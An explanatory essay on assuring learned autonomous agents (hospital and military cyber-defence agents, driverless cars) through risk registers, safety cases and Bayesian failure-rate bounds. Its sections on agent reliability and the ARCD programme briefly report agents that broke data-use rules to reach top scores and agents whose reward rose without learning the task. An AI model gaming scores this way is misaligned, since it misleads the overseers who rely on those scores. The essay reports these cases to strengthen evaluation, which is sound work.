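# Assuring autonomous agents with an evolving risk register

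## What a risk register is, and why one test is not enough for a learned agent

Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system is safe and fit for use. Engineers have long done it for aircraft, railways and power stations. Most of the work is gathering evidence and presenting it so that whoever decides whether to use the system can judge how far to trust it. In *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, assurance means a compelling case that a system deserves trust, which is less than a guarantee.

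A learned agent is a system that chooses its own actions and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include driverless cars, programs that defend a computer network without waiting for an operator, and coding agents that write and run software. People want such systems because they can respond to situations that nobody programmed them to handle, but Dstl observes that this ability also makes them hard to assure.

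A risk register is a list of risks, each with its likelihood, severity, evidence, owner and planned action. Organisations keep registers for financial and legal risks as well as for safety. Safety engineers who keep one for a single system call it a hazard log. Unlike a test certificate, a register is supposed to change as people learn more.

### One entry, field by field

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the harm's probability and severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes both definitions from the international standards. The invented register entry below concerns an agent that guards a hospital's computer network and can disconnect any machine it classes as compromised.

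| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent disconnects a healthy server that holds patient records |
| Cause | Large night-time backups resemble data theft, and the training data held few of them |
| Likelihood | About 0.5% of alerts |
| Severity | High: wards lose access to records for up to 20 minutes |
| Uncertainty | The true rate is below 1.5% with 95% probability, if the trials resemble live alerts |
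| Evidence | 200 simulated alerts with no wrongful disconnection, agent version 3.1; expires when the developer retrains the agent |
| Owner | The hospital's head of network operations |
| Next action | Run 300 more trials, with night-time traffic; until then a person approves every disconnection of a clinical server |
| Review trigger | Retraining, a new clinical system on the network, or any wrongful disconnection in service |

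The 1.5% is a 95% upper bound, meaning that the true failure rate is believed, with 95% probability, to be no higher. If the agent fails on a share *p* of alerts, the chance of 200 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^200, which is still about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. Someone who thought every value of *p* equally likely before seeing the 200 clean trials would afterwards be 95% sure that *p* is below 1.5%, and would expect it to be about 0.5%. A tester could describe the 200 trials as a perfect score, but at 200 alerts a week, a failure rate of 1.5% would mean an average of three wrongful disconnections every week.

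Common templates leave some of these fields out. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a register with twelve elements, including likelihood, impact, the cost of the response, the owner and the status. None of the twelve records how uncertain the estimate is or what evidence supports it. Assumptions and the date of the next assessment can go into a linked "risk detail record", which keeps the register short. This is sensible for a large organisation, and the guide lets users add fields. But a manager who reads only the register cannot tell whether "likelihood: low" is based on ten trials or ten thousand. The problem is worse when people grade likelihood and severity in words on a grid, known as a risk matrix.

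Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes a related practice in software security, where teams use review and testing to reduce what they do not know, then record the rest as accepted risk. For AI agents, Dykstra argues that the remaining unknowns should also stay visible, that someone should be accountable for them, and that the assumptions behind a judgement should expire when the system changes.

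Safety engineers have long used review triggers. Under ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance for equipment projects, staff update the log when they identify a hazard, when an incident occurs, or when they learn something new about an existing hazard. A change to the design, procedures or operating environment can also prompt an update. Staff close obsolete hazards with a written justification and never delete them, so later readers can see what staff previously believed and why they changed their minds.

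The NIST template gives every risk one accountable owner. ASEMS instead gives each safeguard its own owner, because a hazard usually has several safeguards of different kinds. The contractor might own a design change, for example, and the training authority a lesson, while the head of the project keeps overall responsibility. The ASEMS arrangement may suit a learned agent better, since the developer controls retraining and the hospital controls where the agent may act. But splitting ownership also makes it easier for nobody to take responsibility for the risk as a whole.

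### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty can mean two different things. An agent that receives the same alert twice may act well once and badly once, and engineers call this variation between runs aleatory uncertainty. The hospital may also not know how often the bad runs occur, whether one time in fifty or one in five hundred, and engineers call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not.

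*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two usually occur together, and gives the example of wind on a building. Gusts are random, and engineers estimate their long-run pattern from past records. A longer record improves that estimate but doesn't make the gusts less random.

The same holds for the hospital's agent. Suppose it fails on 2% of alerts. After 100 trials, the typical error in the estimated rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or 1.4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rate. After 10,000 trials, the typical error is 0.14 points. More testing makes the estimate more precise, but the next alert still has a 2% chance of going wrong unless somebody changes the agent or the safeguards around it.

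Each register entry needs both a likelihood and an uncertainty, because the right next action depends on both. If the upper bound on the failure rate is high because few trials have been run, that is a reason to run more. A high failure rate that thousands of trials have measured precisely is a reason to retrain the agent or take away some of its powers, and further testing would waste money.

More trials reduce ignorance only about the conditions tested. If the simulated alerts look nothing like real ones, the upper bound can shrink towards zero while the hospital learns little about its own wards. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, devotes its guidance on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment to this sort of gap. The guidance concerns doubt about whether the analyst has formulated the model correctly, as distinct from the randomness of the events in the model.

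### Tests, evaluations and the decision to field

Dstl defines a test as a check of one specific function against pass/fail criteria. An evaluation combines several tests with experimental use and ends in an overall judgement. For the hospital, one test might check whether the agent leaves a backup server connected during the nightly backup. An evaluation would combine many such tests with a few weeks of supervised use.

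The decision to field the system comes after both, when somebody with authority permits its use under stated conditions and accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards). British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. No test measures whether that point has been reached, so somebody has to judge the costs, the benefits and who bears the harm.

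The decision can also be a yes with limits on use. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) allows a military project to pass a milestone with gaps in its safety information, provided that the responsible official considers such limits and how to enforce them. The official must also consider whether several limits might interact and make things worse. The human approval in the hospital's register entry is one such limit.

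### How evidence becomes a case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers call it an assurance case when the claim also covers security or reliability. In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2019) insists that "a pile of evidence is not an argument" and treats such a case as what a senior official needs before fielding an autonomous system.

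An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument. In this case, the claim is that the agent may disconnect office computers without asking anyone, and the evidence is 200 clean trials of version 3.1. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines the argument as the rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim under investigation. Here the argument might be that the trials used traffic recorded on this hospital's own network, the hospital will run the same version, and a wrongly disconnected office computer delays a clerk by ten minutes, so a failure rate below 1.5% is tolerable.

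Writing out the argument lets a critic see which step to challenge. If the recordings came only from weekdays, for example, the 200 results are still valid, but the argument fails for weekends. This kind of weakness is easy to miss when the argument isn't written out. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two.

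The register records the risks, the estimates and the state of every safeguard, and the safety case gives the argument that together they justify a particular use. In British defence practice, the hazard log is the primary source for the safety case, and under ASEMS, staff regularly review the log to check that nothing in it undermines the argument. A risk case is a risk register joined to the argument that links its evidence to a decision, with both kept up to date. In the hospital, a single wrongful disconnection would raise the estimate in the register, and the owner would have to check whether the argument for unsupervised use still held.

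The term "risk case" has a contested history. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, recalls recommending a single concise risk case for each aircraft type, backed by a single risk register. He chose the name to direct attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea, and risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than supplement them. The dispute is fairly narrow, because Feakins and colleagues also want an argument that rests on risk assessment and runs from early design to decommissioning, but they hold that a proper safety case already is one.

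### What a single test does well

A gate is a fixed condition that must be met before anyone may train a system further, release it or deploy it. The simplest gate is one test with one pass mark, and it has merits.

A single test is clear because the developer and everybody else know in advance what counts as success. It is also easy to audit. An inspector needs the pass mark, the result and the test conditions, and can run the test again if in doubt. An auditor of a safety case has to follow the reasoning and know enough to challenge it. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process instead of the substance.

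A public pass mark also makes it hard for a manager under time pressure to explain away a failure. A safety argument leaves the manager more room to do so. Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, that the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards because such standards are rigid and static, whereas a good safety case adapts to its context. That rigidity is a nuisance for honest developers, but it also makes it harder for careless ones to excuse a failure. Any replacement for the single test needs some similar protection, which a register that its owner can edit at will does not provide.

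### Why one pass falls short for a learned agent

The most familiar obstacle is the number of possible situations. Thirty yes-or-no conditions combine into more than a billion cases. Engineers have always coped with large numbers of cases by testing at chosen points and assuming that behaviour changes smoothly between them. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty will hold fifteen. Tate argues that testers of autonomous systems cannot rely on that assumption and often do not know all the factors that matter. Dstl adds that for many inputs nobody has a simple way to state the correct output, so testers cannot just automate millions of checks.

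Agents also vary between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as succeeding, or failing, alike on repeated attempts at the same task. Agents have scored poorly on it in recent measurements. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had a coding agent find and operate specialist scientific software on four tasks. They tried 432 configurations on each task, varying the instructions, the time limit and the underlying model, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some of the five runs finished and others did not. On the hardest task to finish, predicting how RNA molecules fold, the figure was 72%. The time limits of 5 to 20 minutes probably made unfinished runs more common than in ordinary use, but running each configuration only once would not have revealed this inconsistency.

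*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied one task in more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and each of six pairings of agent and model ran 52 times under fixed settings. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons using three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

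Recommendations for the number of test runs vary widely. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five for comparing configurations. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also recommends five, because it treats one pass in five runs as luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the number at 39 to 113 runs of each agent. These figures need not conflict, because small differences take more runs to detect than large ones. Supporting a safety claim usually takes even more runs. An agent that fails on one task in ten has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of passing five runs in a row. Five runs will expose an erratic agent, but they provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a thousand tasks.

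Dstl requires testers to test again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware, because the results apply only to the combination tested. Developers who retrain often will therefore end up relying on results from earlier versions unless each result has an expiry, a stated date or event after which it no longer supports a claim. Users may not know that a change has occurred. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but could not fix the software behind the hosted service, which the operator can change at any time.

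An agent's surroundings change even when the agent stays the same. The programs in the flight-delay experiment were scored on flights from 2006, and on flights from 2007 they kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program. A year of ordinary change in air traffic caused that drop without any adversary, and the hospital's agent would also face attackers who adapt to it.

The same experiment also weakens the claim that a pass mark is hard to bend. In 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent broke the rules about which data it could use. A gate based only on the score would have favoured those runs. A learned agent can reach a fixed pass mark in a way nobody intended, even though people may find the number hard to argue with. Only inspecting how the agent reached it will show this.

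Tests are still necessary, because without their results a register only lists opinions. The question is whether assurance for a learned agent can rest on a record of risks that states the uncertainty of each estimate and that people revise as evidence arrives. A further question is whether such a record can be firm enough to stop a bad decision, as a gate can. Four approaches are relevant. Dynamic safety cases link the safety argument to data from the system in operation. Bayesian test planning calculates how much testing is needed to support a claim about a rare failure. Defence doctrine calls for test and evaluation throughout a system's life, and AI companies' safety frameworks set out what a developer must do as its models become more dangerous.

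## UK cyber-defence agents: testing organised around a risk register

Between 2021 and March 2025, Dstl paid for real agents like the hospital's hypothetical one, meant for military networks. Its programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), aimed to produce agents that respond to an intruder without human intervention. Dstl's *RCloud Tasking Form* (2021), a contract document, gives two reasons. Defenders needed to respond faster because attacks were growing more sophisticated and could do more damage to military operations, and there were too few human defenders to keep up.

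QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, describes a programme with two tracks. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, ran the track that supplied the agents, and QinetiQ ran the track that supplied simulated networks and tested the agents on them. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), the agent track awarded more than 100 contracts and spent over £20 million on research.

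Most of the agents were trained by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions on a simulated network, such as scanning a machine, blocking traffic or restoring a computer from a clean copy. After each step it receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards actions that lead to more reward over time. The trained agent has no written rules to check, so evidence about it has to come mostly from watching it act.

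### A test process built around risks

In an April 2025 article, QinetiQ describes the test and evaluation process it developed for Dstl. The process has six phases, which QinetiQ does not name. QinetiQ says that testers work in cycles, that the evidence is meant to reduce uncertainty, and that the work consists of identifying, estimating, reporting and updating key risks.

Testers might identify a risk by asking the people who use the network what would harm them most, and estimate it by running the agent many times and counting the failures. The purpose of the tests is to fill in what is effectively a risk register.

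Testers working from a risk register run the next trial where a serious risk is still poorly understood, and can stop once further trials would no longer change the decision, rather than when they reach the end of a fixed list. In *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, the Ministry of Defence now describes testing in general in similar terms, with evidence used to understand and improve systems as well as to assure them.

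### The Demonstration Agent project

QinetiQ, acting as independent evaluator, tried the process on agents that Applied Data Science Partners, BMT and Frazer-Nash had developed. Independence matters because developers who evaluate their own agent tend to test it in the situations it was trained for.

The agents were trained and first evaluated in PrimAITE, a simulator that QinetiQ (2024) released to the public in February of that year. The best of them then moved to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment that Frazer-Nash describes as a full virtualised cyber range, meaning that software copies of whole computers exchange real network traffic. A simulator like PrimAITE takes much less computing power to run because it reduces each machine to a short description of its state. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts, so agents usually have to train in a simulator before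 they are tested in a more realistic environment.

Both environments copied the same military communication network. Two types of simulated attacker tried to damage it while simulated users did their ordinary work. QinetiQ set four mission objectives based on what the users needed from the network and scored each agent by mission success criteria, which measure how far the agent allowed those objectives to be met.

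Scoring the mission penalises an agent for switching the whole network off, which could earn a perfect score under the simpler measure of how many machines the attacker controls. It also gives commanders a result in terms they care about.

QinetiQ compared mission success in several conditions. The baseline was a network with no attack and no defender. Testers measured the damage attacks did, how well the agent recovered the network, and how performance held up across scenarios. They also ran the agent with no attack under way to look for harm caused by the agent itself.

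The run without an attack is easy to leave out, but it may matter more than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the agent users complete 98% of their tasks on a quiet day and 60% during an attack, and that with the agent they complete 95% and 90%. The agent then lowers task completion by 3 points on a quiet day and raises it by 30 points on a day of attack, so on average it does more good than harm only if attacks take up more than about one day in eleven. A test made up entirely of attacks would miss the loss on quiet days.

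### Gaps between the simulator and the realistic network

Moving the agent to PalisAIDE exposed configuration differences between the two environments, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make later agents more robust. QinetiQ gives no figure for how much performance changed. The same company had built both environments to represent the same network, so a real network would presumably differ from the training environment in more ways.

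In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 25 specialists and attribute such gaps between simulation and reality to two sources. The first is virtualisation, because simulated machines, users and attackers differ from real ones. The second is modelling, which would remain a problem even with a perfect copy of the network, because somebody still has to reduce that network to a short list of numbers that the agent sees, the actions it can choose, and the reward. For example, real computers run hundreds of processes at once, while the agent acts in turns.

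Hicks and colleagues also warn about simulator artefacts, which are quirks of the software with no counterpart in reality. An agent can learn to depend on one, do very well in the simulator, and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. They consider simulated users as important as simulated attackers, because an agent trained without users may learn defences that severely disrupt normal traffic. QinetiQ uses attack-free runs to look for the same harm, but the resulting estimate is only as good as the simulated users. If they never run a large backup, for example, testers won't learn how the agent responds to one.

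The evaluators' independence was also limited. QinetiQ was independent of the people who trained the agents, but it had built the environments, so it was partly judging its own simulator. Frazer-Nash also describes a feedback loop in which the evaluations helped the developers improve performance. This is sensible engineering, but the developers learn something about the test from each round, and after enough rounds a good score may reflect familiarity with it. Evaluators can guard against this by holding back some scenarios until the end. QinetiQ does not say whether it did.

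### What the agents achieved

QinetiQ gives no scores for the Demonstration Agent, but other ARCD projects produced numbers, and Frazer-Nash published many of them in its newsletter.

| Developer and agent | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Data Science Partners: GPT-4, with no training for the task | PrimAITE, and a simulated ship's control system | Won 100% and 90% of episodes |
| Tulpa: a team of language-model agents | A cyber simulation | Average score of −125.4, against −273 for a reinforcement-learning agent (less negative is better) |
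| Smith Institute: agents that share information with their neighbours | Trained on 9 machines, tested on 50 | Won 88.4% of episodes |
| Advai: an agent that keeps track of how much it knows | A 35-machine version of PrimAITE | 22 times the average reward of a standard learning algorithm |
| Riskaware: an agent with a model of cause and effect | Several simulated scenarios | 17% to 40% better than agents without one |

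The Smith Institute's *Building decentralised network resilience through adaptive social learning* reports later tests of its agents on up to 121 machines without retraining. The agents kept working when the testers removed up to 62% of the network's connections. Some projects also tested agents outside the simulator. BMT put its agents on Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system, which Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls a world first. Another team began field trials on a drone.

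These results make it fairly clear that learned agents can defend small networks. They date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. But hardly any of the results could go into a register as they stand. For example, Frazer-Nash does not say how many episodes the 100% win rate covers, which someone deciding whether to use the agent would want to know. If there were 20, the 95% upper bound on the share of losses is about 13%, and if there were 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

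Average scores can also hide other problems. Tulpa's language models scored better than the reinforcement-learning agent, but their reasoning often led to unpredictable or inappropriate actions, so Tulpa thought them limited as defenders in high-risk settings. Another contractor, Decision Lab, built a tool that identified agents whose average reward rose during training even though they were not learning to complete the task.

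The most useful warning came from BAE Systems' study of the winner of CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which agents defend a simulated company network of 13 machines. The competition's attackers followed fixed rules. BAE trained new attackers specifically against the winning defender, whose behaviour no longer changed, and measured how much an attacker could gain by adapting. The winner was highly exploitable, so its high score against the competition's attackers was a poor guide to how it would perform against an attacker that had studied it. BAE then used the same idea to train defenders that were harder to exploit.

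Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) show in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that the usual scoring can miss compromises. Most simulators score the network at the end of each turn. If an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same turn, the score shows a clean network, though a real intruder might already have copied the files. Bates and colleagues recorded the largest number of compromised machines at any point in the turn, and looked at the worst 5% of outcomes as well as the average. For each way of rewarding an agent, they trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each policy over 1,000 episodes. On their simpler simulator, the best reward gave a point when no machine was compromised and a penalty when all were. Agents trained with it lost fewer machines to attackers than agents trained with the elaborate mixtures of penalties that most simulators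 use.

The Smith Institute has since worked on quantifying the missing uncertainty. Frazer-Nash's *Applied Machine Learning for Cyber Security* (2025), the agenda of a conference in Bristol that September, lists a talk by Miriam Apsley and Alessio Zakaria entitled "A Statistical Pipeline for Uncertainty Quantification in ACD Test and Evaluation" (ACD is autonomous cyber defence). The agenda gives no method or results, but the title suggests that people close to the programme thought the estimates needed better error bars.

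### What is not public

The register is not public. Nobody outside the programme can see which risks the testers identified, what rates they estimated, who owned each risk, or whether an estimate ever changed anyone's mind. The secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the ways a military cyber-defence agent fails would be very useful to an attacker. Even Dstl's 2021 contract document was published with many passages redacted. But as a result, ARCD offers evidence that a company can organise testing around risks, and little evidence about whether doing so leads to better decisions.

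Rules for accepting an agent into service did not exist either. In April 2025, QinetiQ listed acceptance frameworks among the work still to do. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) had already recommended determining thresholds for authorising such agents. Frazer-Nash was meanwhile working with Dstl to assess how ready the most mature agents were for use, drawing on the ministry's policy for dependable AI. Frazer-Nash had also managed the contracts for those agents, so it was not a fully independent assessor.

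If a risk register has no acceptance rule, people can record that an agent fails on 2% of days and only afterwards decide that 2% is acceptable.

### One entry through three rounds

This risk register entry is invented and does not come from ARCD. An agent guards a military headquarters' network, and the risk is that "the agent takes a vital server offline with no attack under way". Each run simulates one day of ordinary traffic. The headquarters will tolerate this failure on at most 1% of days, or three or four a year.

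Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. The tester starts with a weight for every possible failure rate *p*, multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed results if *p* were the true rate, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

f(*p* | results) = P(results | *p*) × f(*p*) / P(results)

Here f(*p*) is the belief before the test, called the prior, and f(*p* | results) is the belief after it, called the posterior. The test results shift belief towards the rates that make those results more likely.

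When each run either fails or does not, a Beta distribution is the most convenient way to write the tester's belief about the failure rate. Its height at a rate *p* between 0 and 1 is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), where *a* and *b* set the shape of the curve. If both are 1, the curve is flat, which is the uniform prior also used for the hospital's 1.5%. The probability of a particular sequence of *n* runs with *k* failures is *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), and multiplying the Beta curve by it only adds to the exponents. The new belief is therefore another Beta distribution, with the *k* failures added to *a* and the *n* − *k* clean runs added to *b*. The expected failure rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), using the current values of *a* and *b*.

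In **round one**, the agent completes 300 simulated days and never takes the server offline. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(1, 301), with a mean of 1/302, or 0.33%. When *a* is 1, the probability that the true rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)^*b*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/301), or 0.99%. The margin is thin, because it takes at least 298 clean runs to bring the bound under 1%.

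In round two, the developer retrains the agent to deal with a new kind of attack. The 300 earlier runs tested the old version, so the risk's owner counts each as a quarter of a run. Discarding them would return the upper bound to 95%, as if nobody knew anything about agents of this design, while counting them in full would assume that retraining had changed nothing relevant. The discount raises the old evidence, (1 − *p*)^300, to the power of one quarter, leaving (1 − *p*)^75. The belief becomes Beta(1, 76), with a mean of 1.3% and an upper bound of 3.9%. Although nobody has seen the agent fail, the owner brings back human approval for disconnecting vital servers and orders tests on a more realistic network.

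In round three, the retrained agent completes 200 days on the realistic network and takes the server offline on two of them. Adding 2 failures and 198 clean runs gives Beta(3, 274). The mean is 3/277, or 1.1%. The upper bound, which now has to be calculated by computer or looked up in a table, is about 2.3%.

A 1% gate could apply either to the share of runs that failed in the latest test or to the upper bound, and the results differ.

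| Round | Evidence | Mean | Upper bound (95%) | Gate on observed failures: at most 1% | Gate on the upper bound: below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 runs, no failure | 0.33% | 0.99% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Retrained; old runs count as 75 | 1.3% | 3.9% | Old pass stands | Fail |
| 3 | 200 realistic runs, 2 failures | 1.1% | 2.3% | Pass, at exactly 1% | Fail |

The gate on observed failures passes the agent every time, even in round three, when the agent has just shut down a vital server twice. Much like a test certificate with no expiry date, the gate does not require a new test after retraining.

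The gate on the upper bound does much better, and a register would be weaker without one. But it gives the same verdict in rounds two and three, although the owner should run the untried version in round two and read the logs of the two failures in round three. The upper bound fell between the rounds because the 200 new runs reduced the uncertainty by more than the two failures raised the estimated rate. The probability that the true rate exceeds 1% barely moved, from 47% to 48%, so someone who saw only that number might think nothing had happened.

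If the developer left the agent unchanged, it would take another 352 clean runs to get the bound below 1%. The developer will more likely want to fix the fault, which would change the agent again and make the old runs count for less again. Testers of driverless cars have studied more closely how to choose the most informative runs and what to do about failures far rarer than these.

The calculation also assumes that the risk of failure is the same every day. Suppose the logs show that six of the 200 days had a software update, and that the agent failed on two of those six days and on none of the other 194. The 1.1% average would then be a poor estimate for both kinds of day. The owner should split the entry into one for update days and one for other days, and could switch the agent off during updates while the developer works on the fault.

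### Why the quarter weight is a judgement

The figure of one quarter reflects the owner's judgement of how similar the two versions are. It doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and a different judgement would give different numbers.

| Weight of each old run | Upper bound in round two | Mean in round three | Upper bound in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 1/4 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
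| 1/2 | 2.0% | 0.85% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.60% | 1.3% |

In round three, the upper bound stays above 1% whatever weight the old runs are given, so the decision does not depend on the choice of weight. The mean does, crossing 1% at a weight between a quarter and a half. In round two the decision itself depends on the weight, and an owner in a hurry could give the old runs full weight and pass the gate without testing the new agent at all. Having someone other than the owner set the weight, and record it before the retraining, would guard against this.

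An experiment could replace some of the guesswork. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each reward because the same training procedure, started from different random numbers, can produce agents that behave differently. A developer could do the same and measure how much the rate of wrongful disconnections varies between agents. If it hardly varies, evidence about one version is good evidence about another, and a weight near one is reasonable. If it varies widely, the weight should be close to zero. The measured variation would still be a lower limit on the difference between versions, because real retraining usually changes the data or the reward too.

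Weighting the old runs by a fixed fraction also gives an implausibly low bound when there are many of them. If the old agent had completed 100,000 clean runs, a quarter weight would count them as 25,000, and the bound for the new agent would be about 0.012% before its first run. More testing of the old agent cannot remove the doubt about what retraining did, so the old runs should probably have a maximum total weight as well as a discount.

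In round three, the quarter weight on the old runs also has to account for the change from the simulator to the realistic network. Both failures occurred in the last 200 of the 500 runs, on the realistic network, but two failures would both fall there about 16% of the time even if the failure rate had been the same throughout. The owner has some reason to suspect that the simulator understated the failure rate, but not yet enough to conclude that it did. If the logs confirm the suspicion, the old runs should get less than a quarter weight.

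### A register that favours documented risks

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses the term risk register differently, to mean an organisation's "reference list" of the safety and security risks of agents, which each team can consult instead of starting from nothing. The register is part of the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* to help an organisation govern many AI agents at once. They think assessing every agent separately and in detail is unsustainable in the long run.

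Each entry links an element of the system to a type of failure and a resulting harm. The element can be a component such as the language model, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability such as running code. The failure is either that the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks. The harm can be, for instance, a data breach or a disrupted service. One example is an agent that overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries. The headquarters entry would fit easily, as a disrupted service caused by the agent's own failure in managing systems. The framework also recommends safeguards for each risk.

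The example entries contain no failure rates because they describe agents in general. The headquarters can use a reference list to identify wrongful disconnections as a risk, but it needs a register for its own agent to record figures such as version two's upper bound of 3.9%. The general list supplies candidate risks for the specific register.

The hard part is deciding which risks to list. The framework has 20 elements, three ways to fail and nine categories of harm, which makes 540 combinations, many of which make little sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest, as one helpful criterion, keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, and they back each risk in their own draft register with a study or a real example. This keeps the list short and limits speculative entries, which busy developers would soon learn to ignore.

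But published evidence depends on what people have studied and are willing to disclose. The filter excludes failures peculiar to a new agent or an unusual setting, because nobody has had the chance to study them. It also excludes whatever companies and armed forces keep to themselves, such as ARCD's own register. Until BAE trained attackers against the CAGE winner, no published case would have supported an entry on that agent's weakness. Khoo and colleagues say that the list will need continual updating, but an organisation that relies on documented failures can't add one until a researcher has found it or somebody else has suffered it.

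The Beta distribution offers another way to treat a risk that nobody has documented. Before any runs, the uniform prior has an upper bound of 95%, which reflects that nothing is known about the rate. An owner can enter a plausible and severe risk in the register with that bound, no evidence and a planned test. Most such entries will turn out to be harmless after a few dozen runs, and the owner can then close them with a reason. Testers have limited time, so somebody still has to decide which of the 540 combinations to run, and both a published case and the harm a failure would do are reasons to choose one.

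## Driverless cars: Bayesian test planning for rare failures

The headquarters agent needed about 300 days without a failure to show that it takes a vital server offline on fewer than 1% of days. A driverless car has to avoid failures far rarer than that. In the United States, about one person dies in traffic for every 92 million miles driven. Most cars never have a fatal crash, so a tester who waits for one learns very slowly.

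### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

As in the hospital example, an agent that fails on each trial with probability *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of completing *n* trials without a failure, provided that no trial affects the next. A tester who wants confidence 1 − α that the true rate is below *p* needs enough trials to bring this chance down to α, because a system as bad as *p* would then rarely get through. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to α and taking logarithms gives

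*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(α) is −2.996. For a failure rate of one in ten thousand, ln(1 − *p*) is −0.000100005, so the tester needs 29,956 failure-free trials. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs 2,995,731. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. The uniform prior from the headquarters example requires one fewer trial.

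Each failure during the test raises the total number of trials the tester needs, to about 4.7/*p* after one failure and about 6.3/*p* after two.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They based this on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

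Two papers from 1993 had already made the argument for aircraft software, where the usual target was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out that a test of that length takes more than 100,000 years, and that running many copies at once shortens it only in proportion to the number of copies. Engineers could not avoid the problem by building several versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates together, because that calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and checking the assumption would take about as much testing as checking the final figure.

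Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a failure-free record gives little assurance about the future. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. By the same formula, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and doubted that any of it was strong enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

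### Starting from a few beliefs

An assessor who cannot run enough trials has to use what is already known about the system, which in Bayesian terms means using a better prior than the uniform one. The choice of prior can decide the result when failures are rare, but Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, finds no consistent choice in published reliability studies, where the average success rate assumed before testing ranges from 75% to 98%.

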